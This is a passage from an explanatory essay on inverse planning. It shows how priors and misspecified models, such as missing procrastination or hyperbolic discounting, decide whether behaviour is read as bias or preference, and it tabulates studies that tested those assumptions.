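This result assumes that her tastes stay the same and her beliefs are correct. If she may not have known about the doughnut shop, values of V below 10 also fit, and the range is again 0 to 1. If she sometimes chooses by mistake, a single reversal is not enough either. It would be enough if, over the long run, she chose the café in most of her decisions made from a distance, because even with softmax noise she more often chooses the option she values more at that moment.

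In a 2020 draft of their paper, Giacomini and Kitagawa apply the method to the effect of a rise in interest rates on US output. Under one set of economic assumptions, a standard prior gives a 90% credible region of −0.40% to −0.01% after ten quarters, which suggests that output falls. Their robust region, which has a probability of at least 90% under every prior they allow, runs from −0.50% to 0.13%. The probability that output falls is at least 75% under all of these priors.

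They also measure how much choosing a single prior narrows the credible region, and find that it does so by 11% to 52% across their models and time horizons. For the doughnut lunches, the ordinary 90% region for V runs from 9.1 to 16 and the robust one from 8 to 16, so the prior narrows it by only 14%. The probability of preferring the café can still be anything from 0 to 1, which the 14% doesn't show, so an analyst should report the bounds on the conclusion as well.

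Sometimes the prior makes little difference. In *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), standard and robust intervals for the effects of an oil supply shock are similar because the data and the economic restrictions confine those effects to a narrow range. For models of sequential choice, *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) starts with a credible set for the choice probabilities and collects every parameter value that could have produced probabilities in that set. This suits inverse planning because the observer can learn choice probabilities directly.

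A critic could object that a range from 0 to 1 treats all priors equally, including ones that nobody holds, such as a prior that puts all its weight on k being exactly zero. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) accepts that a single prior and the set of all priors can both misrepresent what a researcher knows, and proposes using sets of priors between those extremes. In a simple version for the doughnut lunches, the observer gives 90% of the weight to the original prior on k and leaves the other 10% unspecified. The probability that she prefers the café then lies between 73% and 83%. This range is more useful than 0 to 1, but the observer has to justify choosing 90%.

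### When the right explanation is missing

The bounds cover only explanations that the model includes. In an essay on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans show what can happen when the model leaves out the true explanation. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and would be slightly better off finishing early. She cares about the task but puts it off until the last day.

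Suppose an observer assumes that people who care about a task have a 50% chance of doing it on any given day, and people who don't care have a 10% chance. Each day that Alice waits multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After six days, even odds have become 34 to 1. If Alice actually cares but is a naive procrastinator who plans each morning to start tomorrow, each observation has made the observer more confident in the false belief that she doesn't care.

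Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer who assumes that Alice plans optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. After six days, this observer is very confident that the task is worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes on the last day, the estimate of its value returns almost to the prior average, because the observer now attributes all nine days of delay to noise. A second observer, who also allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task.

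Bayes' rule compares only the explanations it is given. As data accumulate, the probability moves to whichever predicts best, even if all of them are wrong. Trying every prior within the first observer's model would not help, since none of those priors gives any probability to discounting.

Checking predictions may not expose the error either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, and so scores higher than one who understands the goal but gets two days wrong. The first observer's mistake would become obvious if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the person would take it and stop doing the task.

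Even observing people in new situations may not be enough to tell bias from preference. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, Bob is like the smoker who wishes to quit, but he would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the danger or thinks he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking would therefore predict his behaviour in new circumstances too. They mention the proposal that choices people make after long reflection, expert advice or a trial period are a better guide to their values. This requires the normative assumption that reflection brings people closer to what they really value.

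They also suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to what a person wants. Suppose an observer has 1,000 choices the woman made at the doughnut counter and ten she made from a distance, and her true values are k = 0.5 and V = 12. The wrong explanation, with k = 0 and V = 8, predicts the counter choices as well as the true values do. Its log score is worse by about 0.1 per choice on the ten distant choices, but by only 0.001 per choice when averaged over all 1,010.

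### How often priors decide

The table lists studies whose conclusions relied on a prior or on an assumed form for utility, costs, beliefs or planning. In several, the researchers changed a modelling assumption but not the prior.

| Study | Prior or assumed form | Did anyone vary it? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, restaurants | Independent uniform priors within bounds | Yes, the noise prior | The probability of preferring the café rose above 0.59 when high noise was less likely |
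| Baker and colleagues, food trucks | Nearly uniform priors on utilities and beliefs | They varied the model, for example by assuming an all-knowing agent | The correlation with human judgements of beliefs fell from 0.78 to −0.02 |
| Shah and colleagues, simulated agents | Several assumptions about planning | Yes | Average reward ranged from 67.0% to 89.5% of the maximum, and was 2.6% with neither extra assumption |
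| Reddy and colleagues, simulated agents | A prior that keeps beliefs close to reality | Yes, with and without it | The prior improved estimates when the agent's beliefs were nearly correct |
| Banerjee and colleagues, simulated drivers | Known rewards, with inattention as the bias | Yes, they tried a liking for ice instead | The fitted driver behaved differently |
| Abels and colleagues, language models | Preferences and biases inferred together | Yes, they also assumed optimal planning | Predictions of left-out choices became worse |
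| Wasserman and Frakes, patent reports | The same effort every day, in an early version | Heidhues and Strack let effort vary | Completion times no longer revealed β |
| Heffetz and colleagues, parking fines | No effort on a few days, otherwise uniform | Yes, the maximum effort | β = 1 and β = 0.8 predicted almost the same payments |
| Martinez and colleagues, tax returns | Extreme-value costs, with the filing cost fixed at 3 | Yes, the filing cost | β rose from 0.92 to 0.98 or 0.99, with a slightly worse fit |
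| Heidhues and Strack, simulated deadlines | Four wrong shapes for the payoffs | Yes | Estimates of β ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 when the truth was 1 |
| Andersen and colleagues, Danish adults | Utility proportional to money | Yes, they measured its curvature | The yearly discount rate fell from about 25% to about 10% |
| Bohren and colleagues, hiring | Employers' beliefs are correct | Yes, they measured the beliefs | The apparent preference for Americans over Indians changed from −2.79 to 0.58 cents |
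| Enke and colleagues, delayed money | People calculate without mistakes | Yes, they removed the delay | The β-δ model still gave a β of 0.85 |

The estimates for mammograms and bed nets depend mainly on exclusion restrictions, so the equivalent check would be to relax those restrictions. Halevy counted reversals directly, without a prior, but explaining them may require one.

These studies cannot show how often priors determine the result. They are not a random sample, and several were included because their researchers set out to test an assumption. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that researchers still have to choose the prior and the noise parameter by hand. No one seems to have systematically counted how many then check whether those choices changed the result.

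Reviews in neighbouring fields have counted how often papers check whether their results are sensitive to the prior. Van de Schoot and colleagues (2017) reviewed Bayesian research in psychology, including 167 empirical papers that used standard regression-type models. Of these, 27 (16%) included a sensitivity check: 12 of the 30 with informative priors, 12 of the 64 with uninformative priors and 3 of the 73 with priors of an unstated kind. Kruschke cites a review in which 88% of 99 applied Bayesian papers had no such check, and another in which 66 of 70 epidemiology papers reported none.

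Inverse planning may do better or worse than these fields. Even when a paper omits the check, the prior may not have determined the result, because most reasonable priors lead to the same answer in a well-identified model with plenty of data. How often priors determine whether behavior is attributed to bias or preference is therefore unknown.
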